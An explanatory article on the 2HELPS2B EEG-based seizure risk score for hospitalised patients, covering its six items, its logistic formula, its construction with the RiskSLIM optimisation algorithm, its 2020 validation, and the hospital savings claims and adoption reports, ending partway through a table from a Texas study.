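# The 2HELPS2B seizure risk score and Cynthia Rudin's case for interpretable models in medicine

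## What the score measures and how a clinician computes it

2HELPS2B is a point score that estimates the chance that a hospital patient will have a seizure while doctors are recording their brain activity. A clinician checks six items, adds up their points for a total of 0 to 7, and looks up the risk in a short table. Struck, Ustun and colleagues introduced the score in 2017, in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*. They used RiskSLIM, an optimisation algorithm, to choose the items and their points from patient data. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist and co-author, argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models, meaning those whose whole calculation a person can read and check. She has used 2HELPS2B as an example.

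### Why hospitals monitor for seizures

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. In continuous EEG (cEEG), the electrodes stay on for hours or days. Intensive care units need these long recordings because most seizures there cause no convulsions. A patient who is already confused or comatose may have repeated seizures with no visible sign except perhaps a facial twitch. Doctors call any seizure visible on the EEG an electrographic seizure, whether or not it has an outward sign.

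Estimates of how often this happens vary with the patients and the length of the recording. In *Utility and rationale for continuous EEG monitoring*, Bitar, Khan and Rosenthal (2024) give a range of 3.3% to 34% of intensive care patients. They also report that cEEG still finds silent seizures in 48% of patients whose convulsions seem to have responded to treatment. Guessing can leave a seizure untreated or expose a patient to unnecessary drugs.

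How much patients benefit from long monitoring is less settled. Large observational studies link cEEG to lower in-hospital mortality. But *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* (Sharma, Nunes and Alkhachroum, 2022) describes a randomised Swiss trial that assigned 364 patients to either 30 to 48 hours of cEEG or two 20-minute recordings. The longer monitoring detected more seizures and related patterns, but six-month mortality was similar in the two groups.

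Long EEG recordings use scarce equipment and labour. Sharma and colleagues cite an average of 38 minutes for an expert to read 24 hours of raw EEG, and many hospitals have no such expert on duty at night. Technologists have to attach the electrodes and keep readjusting them. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* (2025) adds that, where machines are few, a long recording for one patient may keep another from getting any. In a Canadian study that Bitar and colleagues cite, 63% of the patients who met European criteria for monitoring never had an EEG. Clio Rubinos of the University of North Carolina told VJNeurology, a video site for neurologists, that her hospital turned to 2HELPS2B because it had too few machines, technicians and readers to meet demand. If monitoring could safely stop after an hour for patients who score zero, other patients could use the machines.

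### The patterns on the EEG

The score uses only a few of the patterns that an EEG can show. Hirsch, Fong and colleagues (2021) define these patterns in *American Clinical Neurophysiology Society's Standardized Critical Care EEG Terminology*, the shared vocabulary of EEG readers in intensive care.

The simplest pattern is the sporadic epileptiform discharge, a single pointed wave that stands out from the background and recurs at no regular interval. EEG readers call it a spike if it lasts less than 70 milliseconds and a sharp wave if it lasts 70 to 200.

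Periodic discharges are waveforms that repeat at nearly regular intervals, with a visible gap between them. Rhythmic delta activity consists of slow waves that follow one another without a gap, at 0.5 to 4 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz). Either pattern must run for at least six cycles to count.

Clinicians classify these patterns by location as well as shape. A generalized pattern appears on both sides of the brain at once and with equal strength. A lateralized pattern appears on only one side, or is consistently stronger or earlier on that side. The score includes two lateralized patterns, lateralized periodic discharges (LPDs) and lateralized rhythmic delta activity (LRDA). It also includes bilateral independent periodic discharges (BIPDs), which are two sets of discharges that occur at the same time, one in each hemisphere, but out of step with each other.

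The data support the distinction between lateralized and generalized patterns. In the 2017 cohort, 44% of recordings with LPDs also contained a seizure, compared with 13% of recordings with generalized rhythmic delta activity, close to the cohort average of about 12.5%.

Any of these repeating patterns can have "plus" features, which make it look more like a seizure. These features are fast activity on top of the waves, spikes or sharp contours within rhythmic delta, and a delta rhythm underneath periodic discharges.

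The last item is the brief potentially ictal rhythmic discharge, or BIRD ("ictal" means belonging to a seizure), a run of waves faster than 4 Hz that lasts at least half a second but less than ten seconds. It must also evolve (change step by step in frequency, shape or location), resemble the patient's own discharges or seizures, or have a sharp outline. Hirsch and colleagues define an electrographic seizure as epileptiform discharges averaging more than 2.5 Hz for ten seconds or longer, or any evolving pattern of that length. They acknowledge that the ten-second cutoff is arbitrary, but kept it because experts split almost evenly over dropping it. A BIRD is in many cases what a seizure would look like if it stopped early, so it is unsurprising that 69% of the 2017 recordings with BIRDs also contained a seizure, and that the BIRD is the only item worth two points.

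### The six items

The name is a mnemonic for the score's items. Their wording here comes from *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk* (2020), in which Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues tested the score on new patients.

| Part of the name | Item | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 2H | A periodic or rhythmic pattern faster than 2 Hz, other than generalized rhythmic delta activity | 1 |
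| E | Sporadic epileptiform discharges | 1 |
| L | LPDs, LRDA or BIPDs | 1 |
| P | Plus features on LPDs, LRDA or BIPDs | 1 |
| S | Prior seizure: a history of epilepsy, or a recent event that looked like a seizure | 1 |
| 2B | BIRD | 2 |

Each item counts once, so a patient with both LPDs and LRDA still gets a single point for the L.

The 2017 paper worded two of the items more loosely, giving the frequency point and the plus point for any periodic or rhythmic pattern, including generalized rhythmic delta activity. The 2020 paper excludes that pattern from both items, and also excludes generalized periodic discharges from the plus item, on the grounds that these findings are not associated with a higher risk of seizures. It says the 2017 analysis already worked this way, so only the wording changed. MDCalc's *2HELPS2B Score*, a public online calculator, still uses the looser wording. A patient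 whose only finding is generalized rhythmic delta activity at 2.5 Hz with fast activity on top would score two points under the 2017 wording, for a risk of 27%, but zero under the 2020 wording, for a risk below 5%.

### From points to a probability

2HELPS2B is a risk score, a type of tool that doctors know well. A clinician adds a few small whole numbers and converts the total into a probability. The 2017 paper describes the score as modeled on CHADS2, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. The table below compares the predicted risks with the share of patients in the 2017 cohort who had a seizure.

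| Score | Predicted risk | Odds of a seizure | Observed in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 5% | 0.05 to 1 | 3% |
| 1 | 12% | 0.14 to 1 | 12% |
| 2 | 27% | 0.37 to 1 | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 52% |
| 4 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 | 71% |
| 5 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 | 84% |
| 6 or more | over 95% | 20 to 1 or higher | 92% |

The predicted risks all follow from one formula:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(3 − score))

Here p is the probability of a seizure, and exp is the exponential function. This is the usual form of logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. The constant 3 is an inference from the published table, which lists 50% at a score of 3, because the formula gives 50% only when the exponent is zero. With that constant, the formula also reproduces the other rows (4.7% at 0, 11.9% at 1, 26.9% at 2, up to 95.3% at 6). The odds, p / (1 − p), are then exp(score − 3), so each extra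 point multiplies them by e, about 2.7. The change in probability depends on the starting score. The first point adds about 7 percentage points, and the third adds about 23.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed seizure rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 27% of patients with a predicted risk of 27% have a seizure. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed risk. The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the model ranks patients. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a seizure scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Halving every predicted risk would ruin the calibration but leave the AUC unchanged. Calibration was the main test in both papers because a doctor who wants to stop recording once the risk falls below some limit needs the percentage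 itself to be right.

In the 2017 data, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 2.7%, and the AUC was 0.819. The score underestimates risk at two points, where it predicts 27% but the observed rate was 34% (95% confidence interval 31% to 37%). It slightly overestimates risk at zero points, which is the safer error for a score that might end someone's monitoring. Only ten patients scored 6 and none scored 7, so there is little data to check the predictions for the highest scores.

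The percentages also don't apply to everyone who has an EEG. Both papers excluded patients admitted for elective epilepsy monitoring, which is done to record seizures. The 2020 paper also excluded patients whose doctors had ordered the EEG to judge their prognosis after cardiac arrest. The 2017 paper was less strict, since 7.2% of its recordings came from patients with brain damage from lack of oxygen or blood flow, a common result of cardiac arrest.

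### One patient, worked through

Suppose a patient has had a brain haemorrhage. Earlier in the day their right arm twitched rhythmically for a minute, and the first hour of EEG shows LPDs at 2.5 Hz.

The haemorrhage may be the reason for the EEG, but it adds no points because it is not one of the score's items. In the 2017 data, patients with a haemorrhage within the brain had seizures about as often as other patients. The twitching adds one point under "prior seizure", even without proof that it was a seizure. The LPDs add one point, and their frequency, being above 2 Hz, adds another. The total is 3, so the exponent is zero and the risk is 50%.

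Now the reader scrolls on and finds a BIRD. That adds two points, and with a score of 5 the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 88%. The odds have gone from even to more than seven to one. (The evidence for this figure is thinner than for the first: 28 patients in the 2017 cohort scored 5, and the confidence interval around their observed 84% runs from 71% to 99%.)

If the discharges had been slower, say 1 Hz, the patient would have started with 2 points and a 27% seizure risk. If they had averaged more than 2.5 Hz for ten seconds, they would have counted as a seizure under the 2021 terminology, and the score would no longer have applied. For sustained periodic discharges, the frequency item therefore now applies only between 2 and 2.5 Hz.

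Clinicians compute the score from the first hour of EEG recording, called the screening EEG, and use it to decide how much longer to record.

### Who reads the EEG, and how far readers agree

The arithmetic takes seconds and anyone can check it. Before that, someone with training has to read an hour of EEG and identify patterns such as LPDs and BIRDs. Everyone who entered patients into the 2017 database first had to study a module on the patterns and pass an examination, and the 2020 paper urges hospitals to learn the standard terminology before adopting the score.

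Both papers rely on evidence that readers with such training agree. The 2017 paper refers to "high interrater reliability", and a test of the terminology supports this, at least under good conditions. In *Interrater agreement for Critical Care EEG Terminology*, Gaspard and colleagues (2014) had 49 readers study training slides and then answer the same questions about 37 EEG samples. Agreement was almost perfect, at 90% to 100%, on whether a sample showed a seizure and on the type, location and frequency of a pattern. It fell to 66% and 67% for two of the plus features, superimposed fast activity and superimposed delta rhythm. It was only 21% on whether a pattern evolved, perhaps because the samples were short. The test had no question on BIRDs, the item with the most points.

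Routine recordings are harder to classify. *Interrater Reliability of Expert Electroencephalographers Identifying Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns* (Jing, Ge and colleagues, 2023) drew on 2,711 EEGs recorded for clinical reasons at Massachusetts General Hospital. Thirty experts each classified a share of 50,697 ten-second segments as seizure, LPD, LRDA, one of the two generalized patterns, or "other". Two experts gave the same answer 52% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.42 (kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). An expert matched the majority view 65% of the time. These figures may understate agreement in practice, where readers see much more than ten seconds of a recording. But in *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* (2026), five reviewers who labelled whole recordings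 agreed only 70.5% of the time.

Experts also disagree about single spikes and sharp waves. *Interrater reliability of interictal EEG waveforms in Lennox–Gastaut Syndrome* cites a kappa of 0.487 from a study in which clinical experts scored 13,262 candidate discharges.

Jing and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to thresholds. The experts seemed to see much the same thing, but some needed less evidence than others before naming a pattern. A lenient reader's patients would therefore tend to get higher 2HELPS2B scores than a strict reader's. One judgement can also change the score by more than one point. If the patient with the twitching arm had a slow rhythm at 2.5 Hz instead of LPDs, a reader who called it lateralized would give 3 points, for a risk of 50%. A reader who called it generalized would give neither the L point nor the frequency point, which leaves 1 point and a risk of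 12%.

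## How RiskSLIM built the score from patient data

### The recordings

Struck and colleagues built 2HELPS2B from 5,427 cEEG recordings of 4,772 patients. Emory University Hospital, Brigham and Women's Hospital and Yale University Hospital had entered the findings into a shared research database over three years. Each recording ran for at least six hours, and about one in eight contained a seizure. (The exact figures do not quite add up. The paper gives 719 recordings with seizures as 12.52%, which is the right percentage for 5,742 recordings, not 5,427. The counts in its calibration plot also total 5,742.)

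The team started with 24 candidate variables, or 29 by another count in the same paper. Besides the EEG patterns, these included a history of seizures and diagnoses such as stroke, infection and brain tumour. Before the algorithm was run, doctors merged findings that carried a similar risk and rarely occurred together, to keep the model small. LPDs, LRDA and BIPDs came to share one item this way, although 44% of recordings with LPDs contained a seizure, against 28% for each of the other two. For the frequency item, the team tried a cut-off at every half hertz from 0.5 to 3 and kept the most predictive one.

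### Forecast or association?

RiskSLIM's inventors, Ustun and Rudin, describe the same data differently from Struck and colleagues, who name three hospitals and count any seizure during the recording. Their 2019 paper, *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, reports 41 hospitals and defines the outcome as a seizure in the next 24 hours in a patient who has already spent 24 hours in intensive care. Their *Optimized Scoring Systems* reports three hospitals but also defines the outcome as a seizure "within 24 hours".

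The clinical paper is probably more reliable here, because the doctors who collected the data co-wrote it. According to that paper, the database did not record how long each EEG lasted, which is hard to reconcile with a 24-hour window.

This determines whether the 2017 percentages are forecasts. If the outcome were a seizure in the next 24 hours, the findings would come first. In the clinical study, the findings and the seizures came from the same recording, and the published method did not require a pattern to appear before the seizure. A patient could have a seizure in the second hour and LPDs in the tenth, and the recording would still count as evidence for the LPD item. The 50% risk at three points therefore means that half of the recordings that scored three points also contained a seizure at some time. It does not show that a patient with three points after an hour has a 50% chance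 of having a seizure later.

Struck and colleagues recognized part of this problem and advised caution with recordings shorter than six hours. They proposed computing the score at the first reading, usually within half an hour, when more than 68% of EEG abnormalities are visible. They would then revise it after six to eight hours, when 95% of epileptiform abnormalities have appeared. The 2020 validation later tested whether a score from the first hour predicts later seizures.

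### The problem RiskSLIM solves

Doctors had no standard way to turn data like these into a point score. A panel of experts chose the items and points for the CHADS2 stroke score, while other teams fit a regression and round the results. Struck's team had tried traditional approaches and "got stuck" before turning to Rudin and Ustun, he told Research Triangle in *Duke researchers help create machine learning scorecard for seizures that’s saving lives*.

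RiskSLIM treats the whole task as a single optimisation problem. It looks for the weights that minimise

average loss + C₀ × (number of items used)

where the loss for one patient is

log(1 + exp(−y × s))

Here y is +1 if the patient had a seizure and −1 if not, and s is the patient's total points plus a constant. For 2HELPS2B, s is the score minus 3.

The first term is the logistic loss, which ordinary logistic regression also minimises. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. A patient with one point has a predicted risk of 12%, so the loss is 0.13 if they have no seizure and 2.13 if they do. At three points the predicted risk is 50%, and the loss is 0.69 either way.

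Minimising this loss favours predicted risks that match how often seizures actually occur. If 100 patients have identical findings and 27 of them have seizures, their total loss is lowest when the predicted risk is exactly 27%. RiskSLIM cannot set the risk for each group separately, because all the groups share the same few weights, so it searches for the weights that fit best overall.

The second term penalizes complexity, so an item stays in the model only if it lowers the average loss by more than C₀. When the designers know how many items they can accept, Ustun and Rudin recommend setting a firm limit and making C₀ tiny (they use values such as 0.00000001), so that the limit controls the model's size and the penalty has almost no effect on the fit.

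Each weight in 2HELPS2B also had to be a whole number from −10 to 10, and at most six could be nonzero. Some weights could not be negative, so that a prior seizure, for example, could never lower the predicted risk.

Each point multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7, so ten points would multiply them by about 22,000, which is why a search that allowed weights up to 10 returned only ones and a two. In the raw data, a prior seizure multiplied the odds by 2.66, almost exactly one point. BIRDs multiplied them by 18.8, or about three points. But patients with BIRDs often have other findings on the list, so adding up the raw values would count the same risk twice. RiskSLIM avoids this by fitting all the weights together, which gives BIRDs two points.

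Finding the best score is difficult because there are so many possibilities. With 24 candidates, there are about 8.6 trillion ways to pick six and give each a nonzero whole-number weight between −10 and 10, before applying any rules about signs. Problems of this type are NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly.

### Why rounding fails

The obvious shortcut is to fit a regression with decimal weights and round them. Ustun and Rudin print a model of this kind, which they fitted to the seizure data with penalised logistic regression:

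s = −2.35 + 0.91 × (LPDs, LRDA or BIPDs present) + 0.03 × (prior seizure) + 0.61 × (highest LPD frequency in Hz)

Rounding to the nearest whole number changes the weights to −2, 1, 0 and 1, which removes prior seizure from the model. The constant moves from −2.35 to −2, raising the predicted risk for a patient with none of the findings from 8.7% to 11.9%. For a patient with LPDs at 2 Hz and no prior seizure, the predicted risk rises from 45% to 73%, because all three remaining numbers happened to round upwards and the errors added up.

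Rounding a weight of 0.03 to zero does little harm in itself, since the weight changes the odds by only 3%. But the weight is surprisingly small, given that prior seizure multiplies the raw odds by 2.66. The penalty in penalised regression probably shrank it. The penalty grows with the size of the weights, and one strong enough to push most of them to zero also shrinks the rest. A useful item's weight may therefore fall below 0.5 before rounding, and then round to zero.

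Some teams multiply all the weights by a constant before rounding, to keep the small ones from becoming zero. If the largest weight in this example became 5, the presence of LPDs, LRDA or BIPDs would multiply the odds by 148 instead of 2.5. Rescaling might keep the patients in the same order of risk, but it would distort the predicted percentages. Another common method gives every item one point. On the seizure data, with a limit of four items, Ustun and Rudin measured a calibration error of 4.4% for the decimal regression, 7.0% after plain rounding, 12.4% after rescaling and rounding, and 24.6% with one point for every item. The AUC stayed between 0.742 and 0.761, so a team that checked only the AUC would miss the increase in calibration error.

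### How the search works

RiskSLIM searches directly among whole-number weights, so it does not need to round a finished model. Its lattice cutting plane algorithm relies on the logistic loss being convex, or shaped like a bowl. A flat plane that touches the bowl at one point never rises above it, so each such plane, called a cut, gives an estimate of the loss that is never too high. With many cuts, the highest one at each point closely approximates the loss from below, and a computer can minimise this approximation much faster than the true loss.

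An older type of cutting plane algorithm adds one cut at a time. Before each new cut, it finds the best whole-number solution to the faceted problem, which takes longer with each added cut. In Ustun and Rudin's test on artificial data with 50,000 cases and 20 variables, the algorithm stalled at the 86th cut and still had a poor model after six hours.

The lattice version combines the cuts with branch-and-bound, a way of searching by dividing up the possibilities. It starts with the full range of allowed weights as one region and then repeats these steps:

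1. It picks a region and minimises the faceted loss plus the penalty there, with fractional weights allowed. This is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The result is a lower bound, because no whole-number solution in the region can do better.
2. If a weight comes out fractional, say 1.4, it splits the region in two, one part with that weight at 1 or less and the other with it at 2 or more. No whole-number solution gets lost, since none lies between 1 and 2.
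3. If all the weights are whole numbers, it computes the true loss from the patient data and adds a new cut at that point. If this is the best solution so far, its value becomes the new upper bound.
4. It discards every region whose lower bound is no better than the best solution found, and every region where no solution satisfies the rules.

The optimal value lies between the upper bound (the value of the best solution found so far) and the lowest bound among the regions still open. The optimality gap is the difference between these two bounds divided by the upper bound. If the best solution has a value of 0.300 and no open region can go below 0.291, the gap is 3%. A gap of zero proves that no better score exists under the same rules, even though the search hasn't tried all the trillions of combinations.

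On the test where the older method failed, the lattice algorithm came within 10% of the optimal value in nine minutes and found the best score in just under four hours. It spent the rest of its six hours working toward a proof that no better score existed. This is typical of such searches, because proving that a solution is best can take longer than finding it. Ustun and Rudin added several shortcuts, including one that takes each whole-number solution and changes one weight at a time for as long as that lowers the loss. The algorithm uses the patient data only to compute losses and cuts, so for a given number of variables, its running time grows in proportion to the number of patients.

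A gap of zero guarantees that a score is the best possible only for the patients in the data set and the candidate variables on offer. It does not show whether the score will work in another hospital. The search also does not always reach a gap of zero. On six public data sets, with a limit of five items and 20 minutes, it did so on two and left gaps of 3.5% to 27.8% on the others. Neither Struck and colleagues nor Ustun and Rudin report a gap for 2HELPS2B, so the published record does not establish that it is the best possible six-item score for its data.

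### How it compared with regression

Struck and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation to estimate how the score would perform on recordings that were not used to fit it. They split the data at random into five parts, fitted a model on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing. For penalised logistic regression, they tried more than 1,100 settings and kept the one with the best AUC. The table shows the averages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

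| Model | Calibration error | AUC | Variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiskSLIM (2HELPS2B) | 2.7% (2.0–3.6%) | 0.819 (0.799–0.849) | 6 |
| Penalised regression, same limits | 8.9% (7.9–9.8%) | 0.821 (0.801–0.855) | up to 6 |
| Penalised regression, no limits | 2.0% (1.5–3.0%) | 0.837 (0.815–0.868) | 21 |

Under the same limits, the two methods ranked patients equally well, and RiskSLIM was better only in the risk percentages it assigned. An average error of 8.9 percentage points is large when only about 12.5% of recordings contain a seizure. It could easily move a patient's estimated risk across a 5% threshold for stopping the EEG.

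The limits explain most of this shortfall, though, rather than regression itself. When regression could use decimals and 21 variables, it did slightly better than RiskSLIM on both measures, by 0.018 in AUC and 0.7 percentage points in calibration error. That is roughly how much performance the hospitals gave up for a score that a doctor can add up at the bedside. The confidence intervals overlap on both measures, so the true loss may be smaller.

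The cross-validation probably overstated performance slightly. The team fitted models of several sizes, from 4 to 27 variables, before settling on six. If they also used the whole data set to choose the frequency cut-off and merge the patterns, the test recordings had already influenced the model. Some patients also had more than one recording (4,772 patients supplied 5,427), so a random split could put one of a patient's recordings in the training data and another in the test data. These effects are probably small because there were so many recordings and so few weights. They would also inflate the regression models' results, so they cast more doubt on the absolute figures than on the comparison between models.

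### A four-item version

After the 2017 paper, the doctors asked whether a simpler score would do. Two of the six items can make a reader check many patterns, because the frequency item applies to several and the L item covers three. Ustun and Rudin therefore ran RiskSLIM again with a limit of four items and a longer list of rules. The model could use variables about specific patterns or about any pattern, but not both. It could treat frequency as a number or as a set of cut-offs, but not both, with at most two cut-offs for any one pattern.

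The search found the best score under these rules within 20 minutes, with an optimality gap of 0.0%. In cross-validation, the score had a calibration error of 2.5% and an AUC of 0.801. Its reader has to look for only three EEG findings: LPDs, BIRDs and sporadic epileptiform discharges. Rudin and Ustun print a four-item table that gives two points each for BIRDs and LPDs and one each for prior seizure and epileptiform discharges. This table may show an earlier version of the score, because Ustun and Rudin state that a single epileptiform discharge finding is enough to reach two points.

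The usual rounding methods broke at least one of the rules. For a fairer comparison, Ustun and Rudin designed six stronger methods. Each fits 1,100 regression models, rounds them all and keeps the best one that meets all the rules. Depending on the method, only 2% to 20% of the rounded models did. The best of the six methods had a calibration error of 2.8%, close to RiskSLIM's, but an AUC of only 0.745.

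Rounding cannot be the main reason for that lower AUC, because a four-item regression with unrounded weights had an AUC of only 0.742. The regression had picked weaker items or shrunk their weights too far. RiskSLIM chooses the items and their points together, which seems to have mattered more with four items than with six, where the AUCs were level.

Each rounding method also required 33,000 fitted models, compared with six for RiskSLIM (one final model and five for cross-validation), because testing 1,100 settings fairly takes 30 fits per setting. These counts are a poor guide to computing time, since a regression fit is usually very fast and a RiskSLIM fit can take 20 minutes. With RiskSLIM, researchers don't have to sort through models and discard those that break the rules.

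The proof of optimality also helped the doctors decide which rules to keep. Using only the rounding methods, they could have concluded that their rules made an AUC of 0.80 impossible, and relaxed rules they cared about. With RiskSLIM, they could see how much each rule reduced the score's performance. A fifth item would have raised the AUC from 0.801 to 0.816, with a calibration error of 3.4%, but they decided against it because the extra item, the frequency of any pattern, takes time to check. The 2020 validation nevertheless tested the original six-item score.

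## Validation in new patients and use in hospitals

### The 2020 validation

The 2017 study left open whether a score from the first hour of EEG could forecast later seizures. According to The Hospitalist, the neurologists Czeisler and Claassen warned in an editorial when the score came out that nobody had validated it on less than six hours of EEG. They added that the acceptable level of risk was still unclear.

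Struck and colleagues addressed the first point in a 2020 validation study of 2,111 adults who had EEG recordings of at least 12 hours between 2012 and 2019. The patients came from six centres, five in the United States and one in Brussels, with 1,000 from Massachusetts General Hospital. The study was retrospective and took all its data from existing medical records and EEG reports. Seizures occurred in 471 patients (22.3%), compared with about 12.5% of recordings in the 2017 study.

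That difference made the test harder, because a model fitted where seizures are rare can be inaccurate where they are common. The team first scored whole recordings, as in 2017. The observed seizure rates were 4%, 15%, 34%, 55% and 75% for scores of 0 to 4, and 93% for scores of 5 or more. For scores of 1 or more, these rates were 2 to 7 percentage points above the predictions, so the score slightly understated the risk. The calibration error was 4.0% (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 6.2%), which met the team's target of less than 5%. The AUC was 0.804, close to the 2017 value of 0.819.

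The more useful test used only the first hour. The team excluded patients who had a seizure during that hour, so every seizure counted came after the findings used to predict it. The calibration error was 4.2%, although the upper end of its confidence interval was 7.1%. Later seizures occurred in 3.1% of patients who scored 0, 12.0% of those who scored 1, and 26.6% of those who scored 2 or more.

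The last figure is lower than the formula implies. The formula gives 27% for exactly two points and 50% for three, so a group that includes both should average well above 27%. High scores after one hour therefore probably overstate the chance of a later seizure, perhaps because many of the highest-risk patients had already had a seizure in that hour. The paper gives no separate first-hour result for three points, so the 50% risk in the table has not been tested as a forecast.

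The three groups also add up to only 1,501 patients. Seizures in the first hour explain some of the missing 610, but probably not most, because only 10.9% of patients at the two centres with exact seizure times had a seizure that early. The paper does not account for the other missing patients.

The validation study used new patients, but five of its 16 authors had helped develop the score, including Struck and Westover, who did the statistical analysis. Rudin and Ustun were not authors. Emory University contributed different patients to the development and validation studies.

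The team also treated any finding missing from the records as absent. If a reader saw a BIRD but left it out of the report, the patient's score was two points too low. Such errors move high-risk patients into the low-score groups, so the score might do better when readers look for every item.

### How the team chose the recording times

To turn these risks into a rule for when to stop EEG monitoring, Struck and colleagues needed to know when the seizures happened. They used data on 1,407 patients from Massachusetts General and the Brussels hospital, which had recorded the time of each patient's first seizure to the minute. They excluded the 154 patients who had a seizure in the first hour and analysed the other 1,253 over the next 72 hours.

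Many recordings ended before 72 hours, so the team used Kaplan–Meier survival analysis. A simple count would have treated a patient whose EEG stopped after 15 hours without a seizure as seizure-free for three days. The Kaplan–Meier method lowers the estimated seizure-free share each time a patient has a first seizure, by an amount that depends on how many patients are still on the EEG. Patients drop out of the calculation when their recordings end, and the method assumes that they had the same risk as those still connected. Doctors probably disconnect the safest-looking patients first, in which case the method somewhat overstates the later risk.

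The team used the resulting curves to calculate the residual seizure risk, the chance of a first seizure between the end of monitoring and hour 72, and looked for when it fell below 5%. For patients who scored 0, the risk was already below 5% after the first hour. Those who scored 1 needed 10 hours of monitoring, and those who scored 2 or more needed 19. The team rounded the 10 and 19 hours up to 12 and 24, which hospitals already used.

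| First-hour score | Patients | Had a later seizure | Recommended recording | Residual risk (95% interval) | Time to get below 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 594 | 3.1% | 1 hour | 3.1% (1.4–4.8%) | 3.3 hours |
| 1 | 597 | 12.0% | 12 hours | 4.0% (0.4–5.8%) | 29 hours |
| 2 or more | 310 | 26.6% | at least 24 hours | 3.1% (0.3–8.6%) | 30.3 hours |

A score of 0 is the only one whose whole confidence interval stays below 5%. Struck and colleagues describe their advice for the high-risk group as their weakest, and they treat 24 hours of recording as a minimum. Many of these patients have EEG patterns on the border between seizure and non-seizure, and doctors may keep recording to see whether a drug makes them go away.

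If the 2HELPS2B score rises to 2 or more during the first 12 hours, recording should last at least 24 hours in total. After any seizure, recording should continue for another 24 hours. Doctors should reduce intravenous sedation as far as they safely can before the screening EEG, and may extend the EEG to 90 minutes for a patient in a coma. They may need to repeat it if the patient gets worse or stays confused for more than three days.

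### How many seizures the rule would miss

The paper calls the residual risk the "false-negative rate". That term usually means the share of people with a condition whom a test misses, which is a different quantity. The table shows how far apart the two can be:

- Score 0: 594 patients × 3.1% = about 18 with a later seizure
- Score 1: 597 × 12.0% = about 72
- Score 2 or more: 310 × 26.6% = about 82

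Of these 172 patients, 18 scored 0. Stopping at one hour for everyone with a score of 0 would miss about a tenth of the patients who go on to have a seizure. The 3.1% is much smaller because it is those 18 patients as a share of all 594 who scored 0.

The rule also misses roughly 24 and 10 patients in the other two groups, based on their residual risks, which brings the total to 52 of 172, or 30%. This figure excludes seizures in the first hour, which the screening EEG catches. At the two centres with exact times, these made up about half of all first seizures, so the rule would miss about 15% of all patients who have a seizure within the three days.

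Longer fixed recordings also miss some seizures. Rubinos told VJNeurology that the older studies behind current guidelines found about 92% of seizures within 24 hours and 95% within 48. Those patients differed from the 2020 cohort, but the comparison suggests that using the score saves many hours of recording and misses some additional seizures.

QxMD, another online calculator, describes the score as estimating the monitoring time "needed to detect 95% of seizures". This confuses the share of seizures detected with the residual risk. A residual risk below 5% means that fewer than 5 in 100 patients will have a first seizure after monitoring stops.

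### The savings that Duke reported

The best-known claims about the score's effect in hospitals come from Duke University, where Rudin works. *Simple Machine Learning Scorecard for Seizures is Saving Lives*, a 2019 article by Kingery from Duke's engineering school, reports that the University of Wisconsin and Massachusetts General used the score for a year and that monitoring time per patient fell by 63.6%. This let them monitor nearly three times as many patients and saved a combined $6.1 million. The researchers calculated that all US hospitals together could save $54 million a year.

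No published study with these figures has been found. Kingery cites the 2017 clinical paper and Ustun and Rudin's methods paper, but both are about building the score. In January 2020, after the reported year of use, Struck and colleagues still listed cost-effectiveness, seizure detection across a hospital and patient outcomes as subjects for future research. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Scoring system predicts seizure risk in hospitalized patients* (2020) mentions an analytics award for the work but no savings.

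The figure of "nearly three times as many patients" may have been calculated from capacity rather than counted. If each patient needs 63.6% less monitoring, the same machines can serve 1 / (1 − 0.636), or about 2.75, times as many people.

A reduction of that size is theoretically possible. If every patient in the table above had been recorded for exactly the recommended time, the average would have been about 10 hours, compared with a median of 48 hours in the validation cohort. But without a published method, readers cannot tell how the hospitals measured the change or whether other changes in practice contributed to it.

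Later work has not filled this gap. In *Using artificial intelligence to optimize anti-seizure treatment and EEG-guided decisions*, Akras, Jing and colleagues (2025) state that the score improves the allocation of cEEG. Westover is a co-author, yet the review cites the 2020 validation as support, and that study did not measure how hospitals allocated their machines.

### What happened in North Carolina and Texas

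Two hospital systems have reported the results of introducing the score. Both compared patients before and after the change, with no control group over the same period.

At the University of North Carolina, the intensive care doctor and the EEG reader began meeting once a day to discuss each patient's score. *Application of the 2HELPS2B Score for Seizure Detection in the ICU* (Whalen, Aseem and colleagues, 2022) reported early results for 235 patients, 57% of whom scored 0. Monitoring became shorter in every group, but the reduction was statistically significant only in the low-risk group. Seizure detection did not change for patients who scored 0 or 1, but it fell markedly among high-risk patients, who had also received less monitoring. The sample was too small to show whether shorter recordings had missed seizures or the later patients had fewer of them.

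The team published a further paper in 2025, which the UNC School of Medicine announced without giving results. One of its authors, Suzette LaRoche, had helped develop the score. Rubinos, the senior author, told VJNeurology that the overall seizure rate was about the same before and after the hospital began using the score. She said recordings became shorter only for patients who scored 0, and monitoring for the others did not change. Her account differs from the early results. A similar overall rate would not rule out a drop in the small high-risk group. The hospital calculated the score only during the day, and after two hours of EEG rather than one.

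The University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston added the score and the recommended recording time to its EEG reports in January 2025. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* compares the two months before this change with the four months after it. The table shows the average hours of recording for patients who scored 2 or less and had no seizures.

| Score | Before | After | Recommended |
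|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4 | 16.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 27.6 | 22 | 12 |
| 2 | 30.8 | 26 | 24 |

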